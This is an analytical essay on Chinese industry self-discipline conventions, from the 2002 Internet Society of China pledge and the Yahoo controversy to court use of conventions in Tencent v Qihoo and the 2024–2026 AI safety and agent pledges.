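# Chinese industry self-discipline conventions and the AI safety pledges of 2024

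## What a Chinese industry self-discipline convention is

A self-discipline convention (自律公约, *zilü gongyue*) is a public set of conduct rules that a Chinese industry body issues and companies sign. On 4 November 2026, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, twenty organisations released one for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user by calling tools and other programs. The news report *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (快科技, 2026) lists Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei, Baidu and a government research institute among the drafters. It describes the convention's eight measures as carrying out a state instruction to strengthen industry self-discipline.

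Chinese industry bodies have issued such conventions since 2002, first on online content and later on competition, data, platforms and AI. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments, which some analysts trace to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that the British and South Korean governments had announced in Seoul that May. The Chinese document may derive from the Chinese practice, in which companies sign to show regulators that they will cooperate, from the Western practice, in which companies make promises to the public about things that no law yet requires, or from both.

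The Chinese titles are a first, weak clue to the type of document. A convention is a code written by an industry body. Commitments (承诺, *chengnuo*), the word in the title of the 2024 document, are promises that signatories make in their own name. Companies also publish promises right after a regulator has called them in. These convened pledges are not written by an industry body, but they can read much like conventions. English names don't help to tell the types apart. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) is about a convention, and so are many English texts about Chinese "pledges".

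### What the text contains

The 2002 convention for the internet sector is the clearest example of the form. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, has the full text as *China Internet Sector Self-Discipline Convention* (2002), with 31 articles in four chapters. Article 1 serves as a preamble and gives the purpose, which is to set up a self-discipline mechanism, standardise conduct and promote the sector's healthy development according to law. Article 3 lists the sector's basic principles, starting with patriotism, followed by compliance with the law, fairness and honesty.

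Thirteen conduct clauses follow. Many restate the law: companies promise to obey state rules on the internet and not to produce or spread information that harms national security or social stability. Others protect users and rivals, for instance by committing companies to keep users' information secret. Several only express general support for research, cooperation and Chinese-owned intellectual property. A few would be expensive to carry out. Under Article 10, for example, companies that sell internet access are to inspect websites in China and abroad and refuse access to those that spread harmful information. The word 自觉 recurs throughout the chapter. DigiChina's translators render it as "consciously", but "of one's own accord" would do as well, even though the signatories already have to do much of what they promise.

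The convention takes effect once the legal representatives of the sponsoring organisations sign it. Any company in the sector may apply to join, and members may leave by giving notice. The Internet Society of China (ISC), which issued the convention, regularly publishes the names of members who have joined or left, and it alone interprets the articles.

Any member may report another for a breach, and the ISC may also investigate on its own initiative. It shares the results with all members. If the breach has done harm and the ISC has verified it, Article 23 provides for either a notice circulated among the members or loss of membership. There is no fine, and no duty to tell the public or a regulator.

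The conventions still used soft verbs in 2026. *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (崔, 2026), a report for the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, quotes a clause of the November agent convention under which signatories "strive" to ensure that models, plug-ins and skills come from reliable sources. The same clause covers risk assessment, monitoring and automatic cut-offs for agents that behave abnormally. These duties are more technical than any in the 2002 text, but the quoted wording has no thresholds or dates.

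### Who stands behind it

The Internet Society of China (ISC) describes itself in an undated English leaflet as a non-profit, non-governmental organisation. It says it was founded in May 2001 and has more than 1,200 members. The leaflet lists Shang Bing as president. He is a former vice minister at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and a former chairman of the state-owned operator China Mobile. The ISC says that supporting policymaking is one of its tasks. Its reporting centre for illegal online information has received more than three million reports from the public since 2004.

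The 2002 convention shows how such an association acts as an intermediary between companies and the state. Under Article 19, the ISC passes regulations and policies down to members and passes members' wishes up to government departments. Under Article 24, a member that thinks the ISC is applying the convention unfairly may complain to the department in charge of the ISC.

Research institutes supply much of the expertise. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to MIIT, helped draft the November 2026 agent convention. A second business report, 财经网's *中国信通院、腾讯、蚂蚁、阿里、抖音等共同起草发布智能体发展自律公约* (2026), adds that the China Federation of Internet Societies, an umbrella body for internet associations, helped organise the work. Four months earlier, the ISC had released a separate convention on AI agents and personal information, with 31 first signatories. According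 to 凤凰网科技's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026), CAICT's chief engineer, Wei Ran, explained its contents to the audience.

The 2024 commitments came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), whose secretariat is CAICT. Luong and Arnold (2021) report in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* that a group of institutions founded it in October 2017 under the lead of four state bodies, including MIIT. They found 567 named members, of which 511 were companies, so by membership it is an industry body. But state-owned enterprises and government members made up nearly half of the vice-chairs, compared with 9 per cent of the ordinary members. They think it is reasonable to assume that the alliance follows the central government's priorities, possibly even where companies would prefer otherwise.

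Belonging to an industry alliance can also bring in money. The medical-AI company iDeepWise won an AIIA competition in 2018 and received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and 20 million yuan of investment from a state-backed fund. In Hangzhou, companies have to take part in the local technology alliance to qualify for certain city research subsidies. A start-up that wants such funding has good reason to sign the documents its alliance proposes, whatever it thinks of their contents.

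The regulators stand above the associations. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) coordinates internet and data policy, MIIT oversees telecommunications, and the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) handles competition and consumer matters. These three and the police ministry jointly issued the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what an app's users see next.

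### Self-discipline as a task in law

Chinese statutes assign this work to industry bodies. Under Article 12 of the Cybersecurity Law, network-related industry organisations "shall" strengthen industry self-discipline and write codes of conduct, according to a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). Article 31 also requires them to send members regular risk alerts. The law dates from 2016, and the current version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a Library of Congress note on the amendment (*China*, 2026). Article 10 of the Data Security Law is nearly the same as Article 12, but it also requires associations to write group standards, which are their own technical standards (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2021). Article 5 of the algorithm rules only encourages industry bodies to strengthen self-discipline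 and to supervise and guide companies (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2022).

All of these clauses bind or encourage associations, so a company that declines to sign a convention breaks none of them. There is little to force the associations either, because the penalty articles of the algorithm rules list the punishable provisions and Article 5 is not among them. But an association with a statutory task has a reason to produce conventions whether or not its members want them, so the existence of a convention is poor evidence that companies took the initiative.

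### What a company does when it signs

On one account, companies sign to signal to regulators that they are cooperative, hoping for lighter treatment such as fewer inspections or the benefit of the doubt when something goes wrong. A related practice provides good evidence of such behaviour. From 2015 the Communist Party had state-owned enterprises write the Party's role into their corporate charters. Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?*, found that by the end of 2018 about 10 per cent of listed state-owned companies had not done so, although the policy was mandatory for them, while nearly 6 per cent of listed private companies had done so without being asked. The private adopters mostly chose symbolic provisions and left out those that would give the Party a say in decisions or appointments, and adoption was most common where directors or chief executives had political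 connections. Lin and Milhaupt read this as a way of signalling loyalty without giving up control.

The Harvard economist Jaya Wen found in a working paper that company texts also increasingly echoed Party rhetoric from 2015, as companies tried to lower the risk of expropriation. The results for the companies were mixed. *For Companies in China, Political Loyalty Comes at a Cost* (Azpúrua, 2025) summarises the paper.

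*Biaotai* (表态), a public declaration of one's stance toward a superior's policy, is routine in Chinese politics. It resembles a signal, but the superior need not learn anything about the speaker from it. The speaker only has to acknowledge the policy in public. When the ISC released its July 2026 convention, the chief executive of one signatory, Lianshang, declared that data security was the bedrock of the AI industry and that the company would strictly follow the convention. That statement has the form of *biaotai*, whatever Lianshang does afterward. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* goes further and argues that state control over computing power and subsidies has made conformity a precondition for doing business.

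In *Beijing's Game of Thrones*, the political scientist Victor Shih examines when to believe declarations of loyalty from officials competing for promotion. His test also applies to companies. Promises alone aren't credible because everyone has a reason to make them. An official becomes credible by spending heavily on a project that a particular leader has staked prestige on, or by flattery so extravagant that colleagues may shun the flatterer. By that standard, signing a convention with thirty others is weak evidence of a company's loyalty, because it doesn't lose standing among its peers when they are signing too.

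Other explanations put less weight on the regulator's opinion of the company. Competitors may sign to coordinate with each other. Agents from different companies can only work together if they share ways of identifying and calling one another, and no company gains much by adopting a protocol alone. The November 2026 convention has clauses on registration, compatible protocols and lowering barriers between companies' agents. 崔 quotes CAICT's vice president, Ao Li, as saying that such cross-platform connections are still in technical trials. Companies would have reason to agree to these clauses even if no regulator were watching. The clauses also give rivals a motive to check on each other, unlike a mere show of loyalty.

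A convention may also be a trial run for regulation. An industry text is quicker to write and easier to drop than a regulation, and its drafters often advise the ministry that would issue the binding version. If conventions serve this purpose, their wording should later appear in binding rules. But a convention can also follow official guidelines. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reported that CAC, MIIT and the state planning commission issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. The November convention followed as a way of carrying them out, though it could still be a trial run for something stricter.

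The last explanation comes from research on European industry. It holds that companies regulate themselves because the state could otherwise impose rules on them, a condition that political scientists call the shadow of hierarchy. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, a 2008 article by Heritier and Sandra Eckert, examined voluntary environmental agreements in two sectors. The threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves. Once their agreement had prevented legislation, the threat faded, and public control over how they carried out the agreement was weak. How well the agreements then worked depended on the market incentives in each sector.

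This fits China only in part. The European companies had an agreement in place of a law, whereas Chinese companies sign conventions under statutes that contain both binding duties and a self-discipline clause. Signing therefore does not obviously spare them legislation, though it might soften the details of a law or delay it. And if the regulator can legislate quickly at any time, the threat of legislation may not fade after signing as it did in Europe.

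### The signal in numbers

Whether a signature can tell a regulator anything depends on what it costs and for whom. Let B be the value to a company of the gentler treatment that signatories get compared with companies that stay out. Call a company sincere if it means to do what the text requires. The signature is a costly signal, one too expensive for those who do not mean it, only if

cost to a sincere company < B < cost to an insincere company.

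Suppose B = 10 and the text requires safety tests. A sincere company already runs most of them, so signing costs it 4. An insincere company would have to build a testing team and delay its products, which would cost it 15. The sincere company signs because it gains 6, and the insincere one doesn't because it would lose 5. The regulator can then tell the two apart by checking who signed.

Now suppose a convention mostly restates the law and its worst sanction is expulsion. Signing costs every company 1, for the paperwork and the ceremony. Expulsion can take away at most the benefit of membership, which is 10. If an insincere company expects a one-in-ten chance of being caught, its expected loss is 1 and its total cost is 2. It therefore gains 8 by signing, so it signs, as does every other company. To deter it at those odds, the loss on being caught would have to exceed 90, nine times the benefit.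 An industry association cannot impose a penalty that large, though a regulator might be able to.

Even when signing is easy, a refusal gives a regulator some information. Suppose that half of 100 companies are sincere and 95 sign. Of the five that refuse, one is sincere but distrusts the drafting, and four are insincere. The chance that a company is sincere, 50 per cent before the regulator knows whether it signed, becomes 49 out of 95, or about 52 per cent, for a signatory and 20 per cent for a refuser. The regulator learns almost nothing from a signature but quite a lot from a refusal, which is reason enough for a company to sign. B is then less a reward for signing than a penalty for refusing, and the signal has become *biaotai*. With the Party clauses in private companies' charters, by contrast, adoption stood out because the adoption rate was only 6 per cent.

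### The Western model and five questions

Under the Western model of voluntary commitments, a company publishes promises in its own name, addressed to governments, customers and the public, on matters that no statute yet covers. It then writes and publishes its own policy for keeping them, so that outsiders can compare its conduct with its promises. A company that breaks its promises mostly risks embarrassment, though consumer-protection law sometimes applies if it deceives the public. Governments often act as hosts, as in Seoul, so the state can be involved even though the commitments are voluntary. In practice, companies may fall well short of this model.

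Five questions help to tell a convention from a commitment of this kind, whatever its title.

| Question | Expected of a Chinese convention | Expected of a Western voluntary commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Who prompted and drafted the text? | A regulator or policy document sets the task; an industry body or state institute drafts | Companies write or negotiate the text, perhaps at a government's invitation |
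| Whom does it address? | Domestic regulators first, then fellow members | The public, customers and governments, including foreign ones |
| What must signatories do beyond existing law? | Little; most clauses restate legal duties or official policy | Specific new things, since the law is silent |
| What happens on breach? | The industry body deals with it internally; any serious penalty comes from a regulator | Outsiders notice and criticise; the company explains itself or loses trust |
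| What state action comes before or after? | A policy document shortly before, or binding rules in similar words after | No fixed order; the promises fill the time until legislation, or help to fend it off |

Some of these answers are more informative than others. Governments have prompted texts of both kinds, so for the first question, who drafted a text matters more than who prompted it. The audience is easy to misjudge because a Chinese regulator may want companies to make a good impression abroad, so even a text in fluent English can be an act of cooperation at home. Duties beyond the law are harder to fake. These duties and the consequences of a breach determine whether signing is a greater burden for an insincere company than for a sincere one. State action takes longest to judge, since binding rules may follow years after a convention or never. A single document can also give mixed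 answers. For example, it may combine Western-style promises with a Chinese-style breach procedure, or with no breach procedure at all.

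## The first internet conventions, 2002 to 2010

When the ISC issued its first convention in 2002, Chinese officials had been getting people and companies to sign public promises for half a century. Two earlier schemes look particularly similar to it, though the ISC's drafters may not have had them in mind.

### Compacts and price floors

During the Korean War, trades, factories and households all over China signed "patriotic compacts" (爱国公约), which share the word *gongyue* with the later conventions. On 7 November 1950 business people in Beijing held a rally and adopted a five-point compact, including promises to support the war, ignore rumours and stop hoarding goods. Other cities followed within weeks. Their texts were so alike that Jun Konno, in the Japanese study *毛沢東時代の「愛国」*, doubts that people wrote them spontaneously. On 1 June 1951 the national association for aid to Korea called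 for more compacts and for donations to buy aircraft and artillery, according to Xinmin Evening News (2020). By October more than half the people in four large regions had adopted one. Party branches had begun to inspect compliance that summer, and in many places they found empty promises. At the port of Lüda, now Dalian, inspectors found that some workers had forgotten their compact. Their group leader insisted that they had one but could not recall what it said, and a union official took a long time to find the text.

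In 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, makers of steel, cement and other goods cut prices to clear unsold stock, and many pressed their industry associations to stop the price war. The associations responded with "self-discipline prices" (行业自律价), floors below which no member was to sell. The State Economic and Trade Commission, the parent body of several of these associations, issued an opinion in support. According to Yang Mu, Zhao Xiao and Jiang Huiqin (1999), in *宏观政策调整与坚持市场取向*, officials blamed price wars for losses across whole industries and for falling tax revenue. The associations based the floors on average production costs. Pan Yong (2000), in *Perspective on the "Self-discipline Price of Industry"*, objected that they could not know these costs, since companies gained by overstating them. Some associations also demanded deposits, which a company would forfeit if it undercut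 the floor. Kennedy (2025), in *Involution and Industry Self-Discipline*, reports from research done at the time that nearly all the cartels failed anyway. The industries had too many producers to monitor, and companies routinely broke their promises. The rival planning commission argued that the floors violated the Price Law, and its view prevailed. Later legislation banned this kind of coordination between competitors.

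### The 2002 text, clause by clause

The Internet Society of China's *Public Pledge of Self-Regulation and Professional Ethics for China's Internet Industry* (2002) survives in Chinese and English versions. Its four chapters cover general principles (Articles 1 to 5), conduct (6 to 18), implementation (19 to 25) and supplementary matters (26 to 31). Article 2 defines the industry broadly, to include research and teaching as well as business. Article 4 calls on everyone in the industry to join, in the interests of both the state and the industry.

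The conduct chapter assigns some duties to everyone and others to particular kinds of company.

| Article | Who promises | What they promise |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | All signatories | To obey state laws, regulations and policies on the internet, and to promote Chinese tradition and socialist morality |
| 7 | All signatories | To support lawful, fair and orderly competition |
| 8 | All signatories | To keep users' information secret, use it only as promised, and not exploit a technical advantage against users |
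| 9 | Websites and other information services | To keep out harmful information, remove it when users post it, not link to sites that contain it, respect intellectual property and encourage users to reject harmful material |
| 10 | Internet access providers | To inspect the sites they connect, at home and abroad, and refuse those that spread harmful information |
| 11 | Internet cafés | To provide a healthy environment, above all for the young |
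| 12 | Makers of online products | To respect intellectual property and keep harmful information out of their products |
| 13 | All signatories | To guard against malicious code and hacking |
| 14 to 17 | All signatories | To advise on policy and legislation, cooperate in research, encourage Chinese-owned technology and take part in international rule-making |
| 18 | All signatories | To accept public criticism and resist bad practices in the sector |

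The convention does not define "harmful information". Article 9 lists information that endangers national security or social stability, breaks the law, or is superstitious or obscene, and in DigiChina's translation the list ends with "other harmful information". The US Congressional-Executive Commission on China found in *China's Largest Internet Portals Enter Into Another "Self-Discipline" Arrangement* (2004) that the Chinese authorities generally use the term for facts and opinions that the government or the Party considers to have "political problems". A signatory could not tell from the text what it had promised to remove, so it had to learn this from officials, whose answer could change after it had signed.

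Under the clause on links, information services promise not to link to websites that contain harmful information. DigiChina's English version omits this clause, although the Chinese text on the same page includes it. The duty is heavy for a portal or web directory, whose main product is links. Linked sites can change, so a company would have to keep checking them to comply. The convention does not specify how often to check, or whether an honest mistake counts as a breach.

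The competition clauses are thin by comparison. Article 7 is one sentence long and names no forbidden practice. Under Article 21, whose stated aim is to preserve the unity of the sector, members in a dispute should first try to settle it through talks, in a spirit of mutual accommodation, and may then ask the ISC to mediate. A company with a grievance against a rival could therefore expect talks or mediation, but no ruling. Courts did later draw on industry conventions in unfair-competition cases.

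The internet convention's heaviest penalty is expulsion, which does little more to a company than leaving voluntarily would, and members may leave whenever they like. Members also put up no money, whereas the price cartels of 1998 held deposits and still collapsed.

Another gap in the complaint procedure is that, under Article 22, only fellow members can demand an investigation, even though Article 18 commits the sector to accepting criticism from all parts of society. If a website sold a user's data, the user could complain, but the convention would not require the ISC to investigate.

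Two of the supplementary articles matter for what came later. Article 27 lets the ISC or a tenth of the members propose an amendment, which two-thirds of the members must approve. Article 29 lets members draft further agreements for particular branches of the sector and attach them to the convention as annexes, so the drafters evidently expected more conventions to follow.

### Launch, revision and signatories

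The convention dates from March 2002, but the exact day is uncertain. The Associated Press's *China Internet Portals Sign Pact* gives 16 March, citing an ISC spokeswoman. DigiChina dates its copy 24 April. Article 26 requires the ISC to publish the convention within 30 days after it takes effect. If the ISC published it on 24 April and met that deadline, the convention took effect on 25 March at the earliest. The spokeswoman may have misspoken, or the launch may have come before the formal signing.

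The revision of July 2002 probably affected only the English translation. The English version is marked "Revised July 19, 2002", while the Chinese version beneath it is headed "final text" and matches the Chinese text that DigiChina dates to April. Amending the convention itself would have changed the Chinese text and required the consent of two-thirds of the members, which by then meant more than 200 organisations.

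The English version differs from the Chinese in several places. It adds a fifth item to Article 9, a promise to remove unlawful information on discovering it, which largely repeats the first item. It also adds a mention of open-source development to Article 16. Internet cafés "must" take effective measures under Article 11 of the Chinese version, but in the English they only pledge their best efforts to do so. The English also omits the end of Article 10, which states that the purpose of blocking websites is to protect China's users from harmful influence. These changes make the convention look a little milder to foreigners. They came four days after the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press-freedom group in New York, publicly criticised the convention, though that may be a coincidence.

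By mid-July more than 300 organisations had signed. The ISC had 140 members at the time, so most signatories came from outside it. They included the portals Sina and Sohu, Peking and Tsinghua universities, and government offices. Government offices have no commercial reason to sign a code of conduct for internet companies, so the total is weaker evidence of business support than it seems.

A notice on Tencent's website (Tencent, 2002) shows how the number of signatories could grow so fast. On 29 June, the telecoms regulator of Guangdong province and the provincial internet society held a ceremony at which Tencent and 20 other companies signed on behalf of 61 in the province. If the ISC counted all 61, one afternoon's ceremony accounted for about a fifth of the national total. In wording close to *biaotai*, Tencent, which already had 100 million registered users, declared itself willing to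 promote the convention "under the leadership of" the regulator and the internet society, and promised to protect the interests of the nation.

In Guangdong, then, the regulator organised the signing of what was formally an industry code. This fits companies signing to show cooperation better than it fits them joining together to solve a problem of their own. However, the evidence comes from only one province, and from a company that had good reason to flatter the organisers.

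In June 2004 the ISC was still inviting websites across the country to sign the pact, according to Xinhua's *Internet pact stresses orderly development* (2004). The ISC's reporting centre for illegal online information opened the same month.

### Yahoo's signature

Yahoo, which ran a Chinese-language portal, was the best-known foreign company to sign. A spokesman at its Beijing office confirmed to the Associated Press that Yahoo had signed but would not discuss it. Yahoo's public relations agency in the United States said no spokesman was available.

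On 30 July 2002 Human Rights Watch wrote to Yahoo's chief executive, Terry Semel, to ask for a meeting. It had received no answer by 9 August, when it published *Yahoo! Risks Abusing Rights in China* (2002). The group's director, Kenneth Roth, argued that a company that carried out the convention would become "an agent of Chinese law enforcement". He also disputed internet companies' claim that their mere presence in China advanced free expression, saying this could hardly be true if an industry leader gave in so readily to official requests for censorship. Yahoo mattered more than its size in China might suggest, because many people in internet cafés relied on its free e-mail.

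In a comparison that also bears on later AI pledges, Roth contrasted the Chinese document Yahoo had signed with the voluntary codes that clothing, footwear and oil companies had been adopting to uphold human rights standards. Roth called the Chinese document in effect "a code of misconduct". It was also voluntary in form, but Roth objected that it committed a company to helping a government restrict its users, while the Western codes were supposed to restrain the companies themselves.

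Human Rights Watch also reported that the ISC was not an affiliate of the international Internet Society, which requires its members to commit to free expression. The Internet Society said this was because the ISC was reluctant to make that commitment.

Some details in the criticism do not match the convention. Human Rights Watch wrote that signatories agree to investigate every website they link to, block harmful information and report the sites to the authorities. Article 9 forbids links to harmful sites. Article 10 calls for inspection and blocking, but it applies to companies that sell internet access, so a portal such as Yahoo's would have come mainly under Article 9. No article requires anyone to report websites to the authorities. New government rules on internet publishing, which had taken effect on 1 August, did include a reporting duty, and Human Rights Watch may have mistakenly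 attributed it to the convention.

These errors weaken the charge that the convention would turn Yahoo into an informer. The main objection still holds, because Yahoo had agreed to remove whatever officials considered harmful and to avoid linking to it. Yahoo does not seem to have withdrawn quickly, since CECC's September 2004 account names it among the signatories and mentions no withdrawal.

Accounts differ on whether Google and Microsoft also signed. Evidence from 2002 suggests that they did not, at least in the first months. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *New regulations require Internet companies to censor news* (2002) named Yahoo's China office as a signatory and said that nearly all the others on the list appeared to be based in China. Neither the Associated Press nor Human Rights Watch named another American company, though a second famous name would have strengthened their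 stories. Google or Microsoft could have joined later, since the convention stayed open to new members.

### News, mobile services, malicious software and blogs

In December 2003 Sina, Sohu, Netease and dozens of other news sites signed the next convention, the Internet Society of China's *Pledge of Self-Discipline for Internet News Information Services* (2003). It is shorter than the previous convention, with ten clauses instead of 31 articles, and more openly political. Signatories promise to hold high the banner of patriotism and to become an important base for spreading "advanced culture". Their news must come from lawful sources, be objective and true, and have the "correct orientation", the usual official phrase for news that follows the Party's line. Under clause 6 they accept government management and public supervision.

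This text keeps almost none of the procedures from 2002. It has no complaint procedure, sanctions or rule on leaving. Signatories agree instead that an ISC committee may inspect how they carry out the convention. Under clause 9, they also promise to obey any self-discipline rules that follow from its principles, including rules not yet written.

Signatories to the 2003 convention thus committed to more, but in less specific terms. A news site that already held a licence and followed instructions would have had to change little. Under the clause on legal qualifications, for example, signatories only agreed to obtain the status that state law already required of them.

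The binding regulations on internet publishing took effect on 1 August 2002, 16 months before the news convention. They already prohibited online reports that harmed national unity, revealed state secrets or disturbed the social order. The convention may have helped make these prohibitions part of the news sites' daily routine, but it cannot have been a trial run for them. Six months after the signing, the ISC opened its reporting centre, where the public could complain about content that the sites had promised to keep out.

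In July 2004, during a campaign against pornography and illegal publications, a deputy head of the Sichuan provincial police told a meeting to seal off all kinds of harmful information, including material with severe political problems. On 15 September Sina, Sohu and Netease announced a "Wireless Internet Honesty Self-Discipline Alliance" to resist harmful information. The three portals acted in their own names, so the alliance was closer to a company promise than to an ISC convention. The timing suggests that they were responding to the campaign, but a provincial meeting in July is weak evidence of why three national companies acted in September.

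China Daily's *China's Internet media calls for self-discipline* (2006) describes a seminar in Hainan attended by the chief executives of internet companies listed abroad. Participants called for stronger self-discipline, and experts and company representatives also hoped the government would improve the legal framework. By early 2006, companies that had been signing conventions for four years apparently did not think conventions alone were enough.

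The head of the reporting centre told the seminar that the centre had received more than 240,000 reports since June 2004. Of these, 68.2 per cent concerned pornography and 8.15 per cent gambling and fraud. The public mostly complained about material that many countries restrict. These figures do not measure how much political material the websites removed, because they would not include posts that companies took down on officials' instructions.

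The ISC then issued conventions on narrower subjects, one against malicious software in 2006 and one on blogs and real names in 2007. Both developed themes from the 2002 text, in which Article 13 committed the whole sector to opposing malicious programs and Article 9 made websites responsible for what their users posted. A website that knows its bloggers' real names can help hold them responsible as well.

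### Censorship or existing law?

Critics abroad saw the 2002 convention as censorship. The Committee to Protect Journalists called the convention and the new publishing regulations a clear step backward for freedom of expression. Another view is that the convention mostly repeated existing law. The Associated Press observed that it conformed closely to existing policy, which made internet companies responsible for content on the sites they hosted.

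The two views can both be right because they concern different questions. Chinese law required companies to censor, so a convention that restated the law was bound to contain censorship provisions. It is harder to say whether signing led a company to remove anything it would otherwise have left online.

The convention seems to have had little effect compared with the regulations of August 2002. Those rules required an online publisher to appoint an editor to check news before posting it, show on its front page that the relevant government office had approved the site, and report offending content to the authorities at once. A publisher that disobeyed faced heavy fines, confiscation of its equipment and closure. The convention required neither reporting nor checks before publication, and its harshest penalty was expulsion, so a publisher that followed only the convention could still have lost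 its business. A publisher that obeyed the regulations would have done most of what Article 9 asks, even if it ignored the convention.

The convention went further than the law by having signatories promise, in Article 6, to observe the state's policies on the internet as well as its laws and regulations. Its critics hardly noticed this. A policy can be a speech, a campaign or an instruction to a ministry, and officials can change it without passing a law or regulation. Together with the undefined term "harmful information", this promise meant that companies agreed to requirements that did not exist yet. Article 19 gave the ISC the task of passing new requirements on to them.

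It is unclear how much this promise changed what companies did. Officials who could close a website did not need its signature to make it follow a policy. But the signature may have made their work easier, because they could remind a manager who objected to an instruction that the company had agreed to follow policy. The convention also gave officials an industry association to work through instead of hundreds of separate companies.

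Yahoo's Chinese portal would have been subject to Chinese law whether or not the company signed. Signing gave the ISC a famous American name for its list, but it also exposed Yahoo to criticism in the United States that Sina and Tencent never faced. Because Yahoo had more to lose by signing, its signature was probably better evidence of willingness to cooperate than those of its Chinese competitors.

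## Conventions between rival companies and their use in court, 2010 to 2022

The conventions of the 2000s dealt mostly with what websites published. After 2010 the ISC also issued rules on how rival companies should treat each other's software and data. A company that breaks one of these rules may take business from a competitor, and the competitor can sue.

### Tencent, Qihoo and the 2011 convention

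In 2010 Tencent ran the messaging program QQ, and Qihoo ran a security program, 360 Safeguard. According to Qihoo, as reported by the news site Huanqiu, their dispute began when Tencent imitated 360 Safeguard with a program called QQ Doctor. Qihoo responded with KouKou Bodyguard, which it presented as a way to stop QQ from looking through users' private files. Tencent then forced users to choose between the two companies. MIIT mediated, and the companies fought three court cases against each other.

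KouKou Bodyguard did more than protect files, according to WIPO's *Qihoo and QGOA v. Tencent Technology and Tencent Computer*, a case summary from the UN's intellectual property agency. The program inspected QQ, gave it a score of 4 and reported problems with 31 of 40 items. It listed the absence of 360 Safeguard as a danger to the computer. Users who wanted to search QQ for Trojans, a kind of malicious program, had to install 360 Safeguard first. A one-click repair then replaced QQ's security screen with Qihoo's.

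In August 2011 the ISC issued a convention on terminal software (互联网终端软件服务行业自律公约), meaning programs that run on a user's own device. It forbade companies to interfere maliciously with other companies' lawful programs or to block a particular provider's lawful content, though they could still block malicious advertising. Both Tencent and Qihoo signed. Tencent had sued over KouKou Bodyguard two months earlier, and the ban on interference fits what that program had done to QQ.

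The parties' motives differ from those of 2002, because a software company gains directly if its rivals stop tampering with its programs. The same companies also cooperated on security services for terminals. According to USITO's *ISC Releases Network Terminal Security Service Self-regulation Convention*, eight security companies, including Tencent, Baidu and Qihoo, led another ISC convention on that subject, and 22 other firms backed it. Still, MIIT had already intervened in the 2010 conflict, and a company that stayed out of the 2011 convention would have looked as if it wanted to keep fighting.

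### Tencent v Qihoo

Tencent sued on 10 June 2011 under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law of 1993. Its main claim relied on Article 2, a general clause that requires businesses to act fairly and in good faith and to observe recognised commercial ethics. Plaintiffs need this clause when no specific provision fits, and the lawmakers of 1993 probably did not foresee one program altering another's screens. Tencent also alleged commercial disparagement, which the law covers separately.

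The High People's Court of Guangdong found for Tencent on both counts. It held that KouKou Bodyguard had damaged the security and integrity of a lawfully running program, deprived Tencent of chances to sell advertising and games, and promoted Qihoo's products inside QQ. It also found that Qihoo had made up and spread false information about Tencent's business. The court ordered Qihoo to apologize publicly and pay 5 million yuan to cover both losses and legal costs. Qihoo appealed, and the Supreme People's Court dismissed the appeal on 18 February 2014.

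The Supreme People's Court's digest of its 2014 intellectual property cases, *最高人民法院知识产权案件年度报告（2014年）摘要*, contains the test the court applied. Conduct is unfair if it violates good faith and the recognised commercial ethics of the internet industry, and harms someone else's lawful interests. To apply this test, a judge has to know which commercial ethics the industry recognises.

According to the law firm DS Avocats, the court stated in its final judgment that self-regulation agreements drawn up by industry bodies reflect the commercial ethics of their field. Courts are to treat them as a significant factor in deciding what those ethics require. Qihoo was liable for breaking the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, and the convention served as evidence of what the law's vague phrase about ethics meant for software companies.

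The court then considered whether Tencent had a legitimate business to protect. Tencent offered QQ for free and earned money from advertisements and paid extras. The court found that this model was legal, common in the industry at the time, and also used by Qihoo. It concluded that Qihoo had built KouKou Bodyguard to promote 360 Safeguard to QQ's enormous user base by disparaging QQ, and that Qihoo was thereby exploiting another company's success without putting in the effort.

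Qihoo's best argument was that the lower court had used a general principle to suppress innovation. The judges replied that technology is neutral and can be used for fair or unfair competition. If technical progress excused everything, they said, anyone could interfere with anyone else's product, and the result would be a "law of the jungle". They asked whether the conduct helped to establish fair competition and served consumers and the public.

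It's hard to tell how much the convention contributed to this result. WIPO's summary sets out the reasoning on business models, purpose and innovation without mentioning the convention, and that reasoning looks sufficient by itself. The same year, the court also decided a separate dispute, over Qihoo security software that had interfered with Baidu's search results, without relying on a convention. According to the court's digest, it reasoned that security software has privileged access to a computer and may therefore interfere with other services only as far as its function requires.

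The dates also raise a problem, because Qihoo released KouKou Bodyguard in 2010 and no convention on terminal software existed until 2011. A later text can be good evidence of an earlier standard if the companies wrote down what they already accepted. But the ISC issued this one after a public fight over this kind of behaviour, so it may have set a new standard. A judge who treats such a text as a record of existing customs risks holding a company to a rule that its competitors agreed on only afterwards. That risk was small here, since few people in the industry can have thought it acceptable to frighten a rival's users into installing one's own product.

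### The search convention of 2012

Qihoo launched a search engine in August 2012 and soon claimed about 8 per cent of the market, according to China Economic Review. Baidu, the market leader, sued Qihoo for the equivalent of US$16 million, accusing it of using crawlers to take Baidu's content without permission. Crawlers are programs that automatically fetch web pages so that a search engine can index them.

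A website can use a small text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which parts of the site to avoid. The file can set different rules for different crawlers, so a site can admit one search engine and exclude another. Compliant crawlers read the file first and skip the parts it lists, but the file does not technically prevent an operator from programming a crawler to ignore it.

On 1 November 2012 MIIT called the main search companies together to sign a convention, as The Next Web's *Chinese government calls “self-discipline convention” to resolve search feud* (2012) reported. Twelve operators, including Baidu, Qihoo and Tencent's search engine Soso, attended the ceremony with ministry officials, according to TechZone360 (2012). As in Guangdong ten years earlier, the regulator brought the signatories together, but this time it did so to settle a dispute between them.

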